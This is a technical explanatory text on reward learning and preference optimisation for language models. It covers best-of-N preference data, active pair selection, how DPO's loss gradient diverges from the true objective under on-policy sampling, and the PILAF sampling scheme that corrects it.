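In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N responses to a prompt from a base distribution P_base, and a judge picks the best as the chosen response. The rejected response is either one of the others at random (best-versus-random) or the worst (best-versus-worst). *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) assumes that the judge follows r* without noise and that no two responses tie.

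They begin with a simpler variant, in which the rejected response is a fresh, independent draw from P_base. Let F(y) be the probability that a draw from P_base scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Response y is the best of N if all N draws score no higher than y but not all of them score lower, so

P_BoN(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

Because the two responses are independent, the log-density-ratio result applies, and the fit converges to log(P_BoN(y)/P_base(y)), up to a function of the prompt. If there are many responses and each is rare, this ratio is close to N·F(y)^(N−1). The learned gap between two responses is then

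(N − 1) · log(F(y)/F(y′)).

A better response has a higher F, so the fit keeps the order of r*, but the formula does not include the size of the true gap. The learned gap between the median response and the one at the 90th percentile is log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59 for N = 2 and three times that, 1.76, for N = 4, whether the better response is a slight improvement or a huge one.

Noiseless selection leads to finite gaps, whereas noiseless labels normally push them to infinity, because nobody compares the chosen response with the rejected one. The rejected response is an independent draw, and it is the better of the two with probability 1/(N + 1), or a third of the time for N = 2. These reversals act as noise, and the sampling procedure determines how common they are.

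If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of N draws, the learned gap between two responses becomes the difference between their values of (N − 1) · log(F/(1 − F)). The table shows both targets for responses at different percentiles.

| Percentiles compared | Independent draw, N = 2 | Independent draw, N = 4 | Independent worst, N = 2 | Independent worst, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
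| 10th and 50th | 1.61 | 4.83 | 2.20 | 6.59 |
| 50th and 90th | 0.59 | 1.76 | 2.20 | 6.59 |
| 90th and 99th | 0.10 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 7.19 |

With an ordinary independent draw as the rejected response, the learned reward is steep among poor responses and almost flat among good ones.

The change of scale affects the trained policy. If P_base is also the reference policy, the optimal policy for the independent-draw target is proportional to P_base · F^((N−1)/β), which is the distribution of the best of 1 + (N − 1)/β draws. At β = 0.1, this is best-of-11 sampling for N = 2 and best-of-31 for N = 4, so going from N = 2 to N = 4 has the same effect as dividing β by three. The policy that maximises J would move further from the reference on prompts where the responses differ greatly in quality, but these data contain no information about the size of those differences.

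### When both responses come from the same set

In ordinary best-versus-random and best-versus-worst data, both responses come from the same N draws, so the chosen one is always better and the recorded win rate of every pair is exactly 0 or 1. Widening the gap between their rewards therefore always lowers the loss, and no finite reward function minimises it. The result of training then depends on whatever limits the size of the rewards.

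If the rewards are bounded and the set of available reward functions is convex, the best-versus-random fit approaches the independent-draw fit as N grows. The average squared difference in their gaps is at most a constant divided by N − 1. This is because, for large N, a random leftover response is almost an independent draw, and an independent draw rarely beats the best of N. For best-versus-worst data, the difference from its independent counterpart shrinks exponentially in N.

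These results describe the limit of very large N. For rewards between −5 and 5, the constant in the proof for best-versus-random data is more than a million, while the squared difference can't exceed 400 for any N. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the two fits are close at N = 4 or N = 16.

### Choosing N and the base distribution

A larger N widens the learned gaps, so the same estimation error reverses fewer pairs. But it also concentrates the comparisons on the top responses. With an independent rejected response and a very large N, nearly every pair contains the single best response, and two middling responses are almost never compared. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce, and a small N with more pairs when labels are plentiful.

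On 16 artificial items, the best N did fall as the number of pairs grew. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 matched or beat larger values, and with 131,072 pairs its accuracy was up to 10% higher than that of N = 8. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and UltraFeedback prompts, N = 2 eventually matched larger values but never beat them. In that experiment, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required twice as many generated responses.

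N = 16 saves labour if picking the best of 16 counts as one label, but not if each pairwise comparison does. The paper gives log₂ N, rounded up, as the maximum number of pairwise comparisons needed to find the best of N, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes N − 1 comparisons. Judges who compare two answers at a time would need 30,720 comparisons to produce the 2,048 pairs with N = 16, against 8,192 for the other dataset. The advice to use a large N when labels are scarce makes sense when a judge can pick the best of many at a glance, as with images, but not for long answers that the judge has to read two at a time.

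A developer can widen gaps more selectively through the choice of P_base. The learned gap between y and y′ depends on F(y)/F(y′), so it grows when P_base puts more probability on responses between them in quality. A developer who wants to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones should therefore sample many mediocre answers.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this with 512 best-versus-random pairs at N = 4, varying how common responses of a chosen quality were. On safety data, adding low-scoring responses helped most and adding high-scoring ones hurt substantially. The other results are harder to treat as predictions. For mathematics, the paper recommends many nearly correct solutions, but removing responses from the middle of the range improved accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the generated answers already being strong, so that the useful range lay lower. On general instructions,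 spreading the responses out worked better than concentrating them. All these tests measure how well the reward model orders responses. They don't measure the scale of the reward or the policy that a given β produces, which also change because changing P_base changes F.

### Active selection against random pairs

The covariance formula depends on r*, which the developer doesn't know. *Active selection* instead chooses each new pair or batch using an estimate of r* from the labels collected so far. Traditional designs reduce uncertainty in general. *D-optimal* design minimises the volume of the confidence region for θ, and *G-optimal* design minimises the largest variance among the predicted gaps.

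If the aim is to order every pair correctly, the location of a confidence interval matters as well as its width. Suppose one gap is estimated at 3 ± 1 and another at 0.2 ± 0.4. G-optimal design would try to narrow the first interval because it is wider, but only the second estimate could still have the wrong sign. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore divide each pair's uncertainty by the size of its gap and minimise the largest of these ratios. They prove that the number of labels needed is close to the lowest possible, up to a constant that depends on how large the true gaps can be. In their experiments on real and synthetic preferences, their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones.

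Trying to order every pair correctly is an inefficient use of labels, though, because the closest pairs need the most labels and matter least to J. If two responses differ in reward by 0.05, a policy that prefers the wrong one loses at most 0.05 on that choice.

A developer who only needs the best few responses can ignore most of the ranking. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) shows that the difficulty of finding the top k of n items depends on the k(n − k) pairs with one item inside the top k and one outside. For finding the best of 100 responses, these are 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs. The paper's algorithm learns which of these pairs is easiest to get wrong and allocates comparisons to determine that pair's order, possibly indirectly through other items. As the permitted chance of error goes to zero, the average number of comparisons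 approaches the theoretical minimum.

Active selection has greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed in simulations with a fixed set of items. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) compares ways of ranking 100 items with normally distributed scores. The best method, Swiss InfoGain, runs a tournament in rounds and pairs items for which the estimated p(1 − p) is high. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley–Terry fit to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better.

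The covariance formula can't explain a sevenfold saving. With scores spread as widely as in this simulation, random pairs have an average label variance of about 0.17. Replacing them all with perfectly matched pairs would raise the variance to 0.25, which gives 1.5 times as much information per decided comparison. Most of the saving presumably comes from differences in how the methods turn the simulated judges' results, which could include ties, into scores.

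The best rule also depends on how noisy the judges are. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) simulated the ranking of students' work. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes gave the best rankings at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise levels, a rule designed to spread the estimated scores apart relative to their uncertainty did better. This is probably because very noisy judges make every pair look close to 50–50, so uncertainty about the outcome no longer distinguishes pairs.

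These methods can help less in language-model training. Responses rarely appear in more than one comparison, and two responses sampled from the same policy are often already similar in quality. If every pair had the reward gap of about 1.6 implied by the agreement rate of InstructGPT's labellers, the label variance would be about 0.14. Pairs with no gap would then be at most about 1.8 times as informative, and only if the reward gradients of their two responses differed as much as those in the original pairs.

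The most direct test, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found no consistent benefit from active selection over random selection. It trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which new responses from the current policy are labeled each round. The active method first picked the prompts with the least predictable responses, then the pairs with the largest implicit reward gap. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two methods did not differ significantly when one strong reward model was the judge, and random selection did better when GPT-5 mini was the judge. Each round of active selection took about 20 times as long as a round of random selection.

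This is good evidence against that method, but weaker evidence against active selection in general. The second step favoured large implicit gaps, so it chose pairs that were already lopsided under the model, the opposite of what Zhao and Jun recommend for learning the order. Oh and colleagues did not test rules that select diverse pairs, or models with more than 7 billion parameters.

Active selection did help in one case, when Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness. With random pairs, some runs collapsed, and accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge. With active selection, the average change was less than half a point.

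## How pairs sampled from the policy turn the loss gradient away from the true objective

The parameter step that lowers the loss on a batch of labels fastest can also lower the true objective J. In DPO, the same parameters θ define both the implicit reward and the policy, so we can compare the gradient of the loss exactly with the gradient of J.

### Noise is not the problem

Each training step uses a small batch of pairs, so its gradient is noisy. It is still unbiased in the statistical sense, because its average over all the batches that the sampler and judges could have produced equals the gradient of the population loss for that sampler. A larger batch reduces the noise but doesn't change this average. If the population gradient points in the wrong direction, larger batches make the training steps follow that direction more consistently.

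*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO has no theoretical guarantee that a lower loss means a higher expected reward. Wills and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee about the share of response pairs in which the policy gives the judge's choice better odds against the other response than the reference policy does. This share falls short of the best possible share by at most the square root of twice the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.01 allows a shortfall of up to 14 percentage points. The guarantee doesn't extend to J, because both responses can lose probability to a third one while the odds between them improve.

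### The gradient of the true objective

The KL penalty in J, β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), is the average of the implicit reward r_θ over the policy's own responses. For a single prompt, then,

J = E[r*(y) − r_θ(y)], with y drawn from π_θ.

The parameters affect J through the responses that the policy produces and through r_θ, so the derivative has two terms:

∇J = E[(r*(y) − r_θ(y)) · ∇log π_θ(y)] − E[∇r_θ(y)].

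The second term equals β times the average of ∇log π_θ, which is zero because the policy's probabilities sum to one for every θ. Replacing ∇log π_θ in the first term with ∇r_θ/β leaves (1/β) · E[(r* − r_θ) · ∇r_θ].

To turn this into a formula about pairs, draw two responses a and b independently from the policy. For any two quantities u and v, the product (u(a) − u(b)) · (v(a) − v(b)) averages to twice their covariance. Taking u = r* − r_θ and v = ∇r_θ, which has mean zero, gives

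∇J = (1/2β) · E[(Δr* − Δr_θ) · g], with a and b drawn from π_θ,

where g = ∇r_θ(a) − ∇r_θ(b), now evaluated at the current θ. Each pair contributes in proportion to the error in its predicted reward gap.

### The gradient of the loss

For a pair that judges prefer in one direction with probability p, the average gradient of the loss is (σ(Δr_θ) − p) · g. Under the Bradley–Terry model p is σ(Δr*), so the direction of steepest descent is

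−∇L = E[(σ(Δr*) − σ(Δr_θ)) · g], with a and b drawn from μ.

Feng and colleagues derive both formulas. The factor 1/2β changes only the length of the step, which leaves two real differences. The loss averages over the pairs that judges saw, while J averages over pairs from the current policy. The loss also compares choice probabilities, while J compares reward gaps.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which how often each pair is compared determines whether DPO raises or lowers the average reward. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so they are equally likely at θ = 0, and lowering θ favours the second response, which is the best. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO raised the average reward. With 50 comparisons of the first response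 with the third and five of each other pair, DPO raised θ, because the first response usually beats the third and the policy can fit that result by raising θ. This made the best response the least likely and lowered the average reward.

Drawing both responses from the current policy removes this difference, because the two formulas then average the same vectors g over the same pairs. The only remaining difference is the flattening of the sigmoid.

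### What the flattening does

The table gives the weight on g in each formula for several pairs, leaving out the constant 1/2β.

| Predicted gap | True gap | Weight in ∇J | Weight in −∇L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −0.072 |
| 6 | 4 | −2 | −0.016 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.498 |

The first two rows have the same error, but the loss gives the first about eight times the weight of the second. When the true gap rises from 3 to 4, the judges' preference rate rises only from 95% to 98%, so underestimating the gap makes the predicted labels only slightly less accurate. It still worsens J as much as the same error on an evenly matched pair. In the fourth row, the estimated gap is already much too wide, and the loss barely corrects it. In the last row, the error is six times that of the first, but its weight in the loss is only about twice as large.

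For any single pair, the two weights have the same sign, because σ is increasing. If every prompt had two responses and its own parameter, descent on the loss would therefore always raise J. The directions can conflict only when different pairs share parameters, as they do in any language model.

The angle between the loss gradient and the gradient of J depends on how widely the reward gaps vary. The loss weights each unit of error in a pair's predicted gap by roughly the slope of σ, which equals the label variance p(1 − p) and is more than five times as large at a gap of 0 as at a gap of 3. If all true and predicted gaps lie between −1 and 1, this weight is nearly the same for every pair, and the two gradients are almost parallel. At the gap of about 1.6 estimated for InstructGPT's labellers, the slope is still more than half its maximum. Typical human comparisons therefore distort the gradient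 moderately, and severe distortion requires a mix of close pairs and very lopsided ones.

### Two prompts that pull in opposite directions

Suppose β = 1 and the policy has one parameter, θ, which controls how much it favours short answers. There are two prompts, each with one short answer and one long answer. At θ = 0, the policy produces the two answers to each prompt equally often.

For the first prompt, the short answer is slightly better, with a true gap of 0.2 and a predicted gap of θ. For the second prompt, the long answer is much better, with a true gap of 3.3 and a predicted gap of 3 − θ. (The predicted gap is already 3 when the two answers are equally likely, because the reference policy gave this long answer a probability of only 5%.) Both predicted gaps are too small, but raising θ widens the first and narrows the second.

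| Prompt | Predicted gap | True gap | Contribution to ∇J | Contribution to −∇L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer better | 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.050 |
| Long answer better | 3 | 3.3 | −0.3 | −0.012 |
| Sum | | | −0.1 | +0.038 |

Lowering θ would increase J, because the second prompt has the larger error. But that error contributes little to the loss gradient, because it lies on the flat part of the sigmoid. A small step down the loss gradient therefore raises θ and makes the policy worse.

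Sampling noise sometimes hides this. With 100 pairs per batch, about 64% of steps raise θ, and the rest lower it by chance. With 10,000 pairs, almost every step raises it.

### The same endpoint by a worse path

If r_θ = r* at some θ*, both weights are zero there for every pair, so both gradients are zero too. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) confirm in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the policy that maximises J is a stationary point of online DPO when pairs are drawn afresh from the policy at each step. The misalignment then affects only the path the parameters take to that point and the number of labels needed.

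The example above has no such θ*, because matching the first gap requires θ = 0.2 and matching the second requires θ = −0.3. If we add a parameter ψ that affects only the second prompt, making the predicted gaps θ and 3 − θ + ψ/2, then θ = 0.2 and ψ = 1 match both true gaps exactly. Training on the loss can reach this point.

Starting from zero, though, small steps down the loss first raise θ quickly and ψ slowly. The first prompt's error shrinks while the second's grows. The shortfall in J relative to the best policy rises by about a quarter before falling, and takes about three times as many steps to return to its starting value as to reach its peak. A developer whose labelling budget ran out before that return could have a worse policy than before training, even though the loss had fallen throughout.

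Lopsided pairs also slow down learning near the optimum. The curvature of the loss there is E[p(1 − p) · g gᵀ], while Feng and colleagues' results imply that the curvature of −J is (1/2β) · E[g gᵀ] when the pairs come from the best policy. Only the first formula includes the label variance p(1 − p), which is small for lopsided pairs. Suppose two prompts have true gaps of 0 and 3, each with its own parameter, and the best policy produces both answers to each prompt equally often. An error of a given size lowers J by the same amount on either prompt. But with equal numbers of labels, the expected squared error in the gap is 5.5 times as large for the lopsided prompt, which therefore causes 85% of the expected shortfall in J.

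The remedy for this part of the problem is to split the labels unevenly between the two prompts. The best split gives the lopsided prompt about 2.4 times as many labels as the other, but reduces the expected shortfall by only 14%. In these two examples, the detour early in training does more harm than the inefficiency near the end.

The theory compares raw gradients, but most developers use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step. Feng and colleagues also used Adam, so their experiments test whether the argument matters in practice, not the exact angle between the gradients. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at β = 0.1, with a strong reward model as the judge. In the version that collected pairs in large rounds, ordinary on-policy pairs gave a reward of −10.16 and a KL divergence of 35.2 from the reference policy, so J was −13.68. A method that drew one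 response of each pair from the reference policy gave a lower reward, −10.51, but its KL divergence was also lower, at 22.9, so its J was higher, at −12.80.

On-policy pairs gave the lowest J of the four sampling methods in this test and in another that started from an overfitted policy. In a third test, with new pairs at every step, the method that used the reference policy did worst. Where on-policy sampling did badly, it was more because of high KL divergence than low reward. The flattening plausibly explains this, because the loss barely corrects an implicit gap that has grown too wide, while the KL penalty in J keeps growing. But the evidence is indirect, because the method with reference responses also changed the loss function.

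### When the endpoint moves

If the policy can't match every true gap, the two gradients are generally zero at different points. In the one-parameter example, J is highest at θ = −0.05, where the effects of the errors on the two prompts cancel. Training on the loss instead increases θ to about 0.13, where J is lower than at θ = 0. With more labels, training stops more reliably near 0.13.

This failure occurs even though the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, and adding a parameter fixed it. More capacity can't remove the error when no set of scores can produce the judges' log-odds. Wills and colleagues bound the excess loss by one term for limited capacity and another for the inconsistency of the log-odds, and a larger network shrinks only the first. When the log-odds are inconsistent, comparing the endpoint with J requires another definition of r*, such as the average of everyone's rewards.

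Even with fresh pairs and a better sampler, training may not reach the best policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a problem in which a reward model can represent r* but the policy class is restricted. Training a reward model first and then the policy finds the best policy in the class. DPO ends at the reference policy, which is worse, and so does online DPO with the sampler that Feng and colleagues designed to realign the gradients.

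### A squared loss has no flattening

Sampling from the current policy is harmless for some other losses. IPO, which replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error, gives each pair the average weight

σ(Δr*) − ½ − Δr_θ,

again leaving out a constant. The predicted gap now enters directly, without a sigmoid, so a gap that has grown too wide gets a correction in proportion to the excess. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with both responses drawn from the current policy, the expected IPO gradient is exactly that of a clear objective: the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself, minus the KL penalty. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses this result to read online IPO as an ordinary policy-gradient method, with the second response in each pair serving as a baseline that reduces the noise.

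However, IPO's objective differs from J. The true gap still passes through σ, so IPO scores a response that wins 99% of the time only slightly above one that wins 95% of the time. If two responses have a true gap of 1, judges prefer the better one 73% of the time. Online DPO then settles at an implicit gap of 1, while online IPO settles at 0.23, because its target is the excess over 50%. Calandriello and colleagues show that with two responses, the two methods have the same stationary points only when judges have no preference. IPO therefore aligns the gradient with its own objective, but the resulting policy isn't the one that maximises J.

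### A separate reward network

When the reward model is separate from the policy, θ contains the reward model's parameters, and the policy has its own. A gradient step on the loss L then leaves the policy unchanged. The gradients of L and J lie in different spaces, so their directions can't be compared.

To connect the two, Feng and colleagues assume that the developer retrains the policy to its optimum after each change in the reward model. The policy is then π_r with r = r_θ, so J is a function of θ. The gradient of J has the same pairwise form and weights as before, so the flattening turns the reward model's updates away from the gradient of J, as it does in DPO. This argument is theoretical, and they tested only DPO.

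In practice, developers fit the reward model to a whole dataset before they train the policy, and they stop training the policy well short of its optimum. The flattening still slows the reward model's learning of large gaps, but policy training uses the reward gaps themselves. Its gradient weights each pair by the difference between the reward model's gap and the policy's implicit gap, which is the weight in ∇J with r_θ in place of r*. Once the reward model has learned that a gap is 3.3, the full error of 0.3 enters the policy's gradient.

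In the one-parameter example, a separate reward model with enough capacity would learn gaps of 0.2 and 3.3, and policy training would then move θ to −0.05, the best available value. The two-stage method avoids the wrong endpoint because its reward model, unlike its policy, is flexible enough. This advantage depends on an accurate reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* also constructs a case in which a more flexible reward model leads the two-stage method to a worse policy than DPO's. When the pairs come from an earlier policy, the reward model may have been trained on few of the responses on which the current policy depends.

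### The gradient through the sampler

The formula for −∇L treats μ as fixed. When μ is the current policy, changing θ also changes which pairs the judges see. If ℓ_θ(a, b) is the average loss on a pair, the full derivative of the on-policy loss is

E[∇ℓ_θ(a, b)] + E[ℓ_θ(a, b) · (∇log π_θ(a) + ∇log π_θ(b))].

The first term is the gradient that DPO follows. The second measures how the loss changes as the policy produces different pairs. Standard training drops the second term by treating the generated responses as fixed data and differentiating only the loss on them. Calandriello and colleagues mark this in their definition of online IPO with a *stop-gradient*, an instruction to treat the sampling policy as a constant.

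Without the second term, each step of online training moves the policy towards the minimum of the loss for the current sampler. The sampler then changes, so training doesn't minimise one fixed loss. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) points out that this affects how well a policy classifies its own samples, when it predicts that the response with the higher implicit reward wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the optimal IPO policy would order every pair correctly. But raising the accuracy on the policy's own samples would also require controlling which samples it produces, and in the paper's experiments, online IPO did not improve this accuracy over time.

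A sampler that changes with the policy can also prevent training from settling. Chen and colleagues study repeated rounds in which the learned policy influences both the next pairs and the next reference policy. They prove that with heavily on-policy sampling and large updates, IPO can oscillate indefinitely if the judges' preferences form a cycle. If the preferences are strongly transitive, IPO can collapse onto a few responses. DPO behaves similarly. This is partly because, under the Bradley–Terry model, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r*/β) if each round's policy becomes the next reference policy, so ten rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1. Chen and colleagues also identify settings that guarantee convergence.

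### The case for including the sampler

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) argues that dropping the second term gives the reward model the wrong objective. A reward model needs to be accurate on the responses of the policy trained on it. Changing the reward changes that policy, so the old policy's responses are the wrong test of the new reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues therefore formulate the task as a *bilevel* problem, with one optimisation inside another. The inner problem finds the best policy for a given reward. The outer problem chooses the reward that best predicts judges' choices on pairs from that policy. The outer problem's gradient includes the effect of the reward on the policy, and computing this effect requires the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the policy's objective. For a policy with 8 billion parameters, that matrix has 6.4 × 10^19 entries.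 They tested their method on simulated robots, where it needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods.

Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, avoid the matrix by substituting DPO's implicit reward, which turns the two problems into one. The result is the on-policy DPO loss with its full derivative, including the second term. They argue that this term encourages exploration, because the loss is lowest when the preferred and rejected responses are very different.

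In their experiments, new responses from the policy made up only part of the data, and a coefficient scaled the added gradient. When a reward model labelled the new responses, a half-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate was 11.4 percentage points higher than with DPO, and training took almost three times as long. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate rose from 39.1% with DPO to 47.2%.

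These gains don't show the effect of the sampler term alone. The DPO baseline used a fixed dataset, so the new method also benefited from fresh responses, which ordinary online DPO would provide without the extra term. Ding and colleagues left online versions of DPO out of their main comparison because of how much compute these versions need.

### The case against

The loss also falls when the pairs become easier to predict, whether or not the policy has improved. Training can't change the part of the population loss that comes from the entropy of the judges' choices when μ is fixed, but it can when it controls the sampler. At r_θ = r*, the first term of the derivative vanishes, but the second generally doesn't, because some changes to the policy would still produce pairs with more predictable outcomes. The policy that maximises J is then no longer a stationary point, even if the Bradley–Terry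 model holds and the network can represent r*.

The effect can be large, as in the earlier example of a prompt with two responses that have a true gap of 1 and are equally likely under the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the policy that maximises J almost never produces the worse response. Almost every on-policy pair therefore contains two copies of the better one. Judges can only choose between copies at random, so each such pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. A pair with both responses would have an expected loss of 0.582 if the predicted gap were right. Producing the worse response more often therefore lowers the average loss.

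Giving the worse response more often also shrinks the implicit gap, which makes the predictions worse. The full loss is lowest where these two effects balance, at an implicit gap of about 0.15, where the policy gives the worse response 19% of the time. Real responses are rarely identical, but two equally good responses have the same loss, 0.693, as two copies, so mixing in worse ones can still lower the loss.

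Ding and colleagues describe this same property as exploration. Worse responses can be useful training data, since a comparison with a poor answer may provide information that a comparison between two good answers doesn't. But following the full derivative produces these responses by changing the policy that the developer intends to deploy. The developer can get the same variety without changing the policy by choosing a separate μ for the comparisons.

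Ding and colleagues got their best results by multiplying the added gradient by 0.2 or 0.3, although the full derivative would use 1. This suggests that the extra term should be scaled down. When the policy also labelled its own responses, a coefficient above 0.4 could make training unstable and reduce performance. That version adds a further gradient through the labels, so the instability may not come from the sampler term alone.

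## Sampling schemes that realign the gradient

With pairs from the current policy, the loss gradient differs from the gradient of J only because the sigmoid flattens wide gaps. When the predicted gap is close to the true gap, this flattening multiplies a pair's error by about σ′(Δr_θ), the slope of σ at the predicted gap. If the sampler weighted each pair's probability by 1/σ′(Δr_θ), the two factors would cancel. Feng and colleagues designed a sampler that does this, T-PILAF ("theoretically grounded policy-interpolated learning for aligned feedback"), and a simpler version for language models, PILAF.

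### Tilting the two responses in opposite directions

The inverse slope is 1/σ′(Δ) = 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ), which is 4 for an evenly matched pair and 22 for a gap of 3. A language model generates responses one at a time, so it can't directly draw pairs with a probability that depends on the gap between them. But e^Δ is the product of e^(r_θ(a)) and e^(−r_θ(b)). Two independent draws can therefore supply this factor, if one comes from a policy tilted towards high implicit reward and the other from a policy tilted towards low implicit reward:

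π⁺(y) = π_θ(y) · e^(r_θ(y))/Z⁺ and π⁻(y) = π_θ(y) · e^(−r_θ(y))/Z⁻.

Z⁺ and Z⁻ are the averages of e^(r_θ) and e^(−r_θ) over the policy's responses to the prompt, and they make the probabilities add up to one.

For each prompt, T-PILAF draws a from π⁺ and b from π⁻ with probability Z⁺Z⁻/(1 + Z⁺Z⁻). Otherwise it draws both from π_θ, as ordinary sampling does. The probability of drawing a and b in that order is then

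π_θ(a) π_θ(b) · (1 + e^(r_θ(a) − r_θ(b)))/(1 + Z⁺Z⁻).

The order doesn't affect the loss, so we can average over both orders. This turns the bracket into half of 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ), and the pair density becomes

π_θ(a) π_θ(b)/(2(1 + Z⁺Z⁻) · σ′(Δr_θ)).

That is the density of ordinary pairs divided by the slope, apart from the factor 1 + Z⁺Z⁻, which varies by prompt. T-PILAF cancels this factor by multiplying the loss on each prompt by w(x) = (1 + Z⁺Z⁻)/Z̄, where Z̄ is the average of 1 + Z⁺Z⁻ over all prompts.

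Each pair now contributes to the gradient with the weight (σ(Δr*) − σ(Δr_θ))/σ′(Δr_θ). To first order this is Δr* − Δr_θ, the weight in ∇J. Theorem 4.1 of Feng and colleagues states the result for the whole gradient:

∇L = −(β/Z̄) ∇J + T₂.

The remainder T₂ is second-order in the errors. If all true and implicit rewards lie between −R and R, and no gradient of the implicit reward is longer than G, then

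‖T₂‖ ≤ 0.1(1 + e^(2R)) · (G/Z̄) · E[(Δr* − Δr_θ)²], with both responses drawn from π_θ.

The exponential makes this guarantee weak when gaps can be large. For R = 2, which allows gaps of up to 4, the factor 0.1(1 + e^(2R)) is 5.6. The bound then guarantees a weight within 10% of the right value only for pairs whose predicted gap is off by less than 0.02.

### How accurate the correction is

The actual error is usually much smaller than the bound. The table shows the five pairs used earlier to illustrate the flattening, with the weights for ordinary pairs multiplied by 4 to put all the columns on the same scale.

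| Predicted gap | True gap | Weight in ∇J | Ordinary pairs | T-PILAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −0.29 | −1.59 |
| 6 | 4 | −2 | −0.06 | −6.29 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

T-PILAF corrects for the slope of the curve at the predicted gap, but the curve keeps flattening between the predicted gap and a wider true gap. A predicted gap that is too narrow therefore still gets too little weight. However wide the true gap is, the weight can't exceed 1 + e^(−Δr_θ), which is 2 for a predicted gap of 0 and 1.05 for a predicted gap of 3. A predicted gap that is too wide gets too much weight, because the curve is steeper at the true gap than at the predicted one. T-PILAF therefore makes its strongest corrections to predicted gaps that are too wide, which ordinary pairs hardly correct.

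In the example with two prompts and one parameter, the predicted gaps were 0 and 3 and the true gaps were 0.2 and 3.3. The two errors pull θ in opposite directions, with strengths of 0.2 and 0.3 in ∇J, so θ should fall. With ordinary pairs, the strengths were 0.050 and 0.012, so θ rose. T-PILAF changes the strengths to 0.199 and 0.262, so θ falls. Training on ordinary pairs stops near θ = 0.13, but with T-PILAF it stops near −0.04, close to the best value of −0.05.

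The correction fails when the errors are larger. If the true gaps are 1 and 4.5, the strengths in ∇J are 1 and 1.5, and θ should again fall. T-PILAF gives them weights of 0.924 and 0.807, so θ rises instead.

Errors are often largest at the start of training, when T-PILAF has no effect. When the policy equals the reference policy, every implicit reward is zero and both tilted policies equal π_θ. Every pair is then an ordinary pair with a slope of 0.25. The policy has to move away from the reference before T-PILAF can use its implicit rewards to choose which pairs to favour.

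### Less error where J is most sensitive

T-PILAF also changes how label noise affects the final policy. A label's information about the parameters is proportional to its variance p(1 − p), which is small when one response is strongly preferred. When the predicted reward gaps are right, p(1 − p) equals σ′(Δr_θ), so T-PILAF's pair density cancels this factor.

Feng and colleagues use this to prove that, if some θ* reproduces the true reward, the covariance of the estimated parameters is at most a constant times Σ⁻¹/n for large n. Here Σ is the covariance of ∇r*(x, y) over responses y drawn from the best policy, averaged over prompts x. They also show that the curvature of −J at the best policy is Σ/β, so the bound on the estimation error is smallest in the directions where an error would lower J the most. The shortfall in J is therefore, with high probability, at most a constant times d/n,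 where d is the number of parameters.

The theorem describes the end of training, because its proof treats responses from the sampling policy as if they came from the best policy. The bound is also far too loose to predict results for a real language model, because d/n is about 50,000 with 8 billion parameters and 161,000 labels.

The constant also hides some of the remaining inefficiency. In the earlier example of two prompts with true gaps of 0 and 3, each with its own parameter, ordinary sampling made the expected squared error 5.5 times as large for the lopsided prompt as for the other. T-PILAF draws two different answers to the lopsided prompt 85% of the time instead of 50%, which lowers the ratio to 3.3 and reduces the expected shortfall in J by about 35%. The prompt weight w(x) doesn't reduce the ratio further, because multiplying the loss on a prompt without adding labels can't make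 the estimate for that prompt more precise.

### The practical algorithm

Computing Z⁺ and Z⁻ requires averaging over all possible responses, which takes too much computation for a language model. PILAF therefore replaces both with 1. The tilted policies then supply half of the pairs, and the prompt weight disappears.

Sampling from π⁺ or π⁻ also takes an approximation. Because the implicit reward is β log(π_θ/π_ref), π⁺ is proportional to π_θ^(1+β) · π_ref^(−β), and π⁻ to π_θ^(1−β) · π_ref^β. PILAF applies these formulas to each token instead of to the whole response. At every position it runs both models, takes their logits h_θ and h_ref (the scores that a softmax turns into token probabilities), and samples the next token from

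softmax((1 + β)h_θ − βh_ref) for π⁺, or softmax((1 − β)h_θ + βh_ref) for π⁻.

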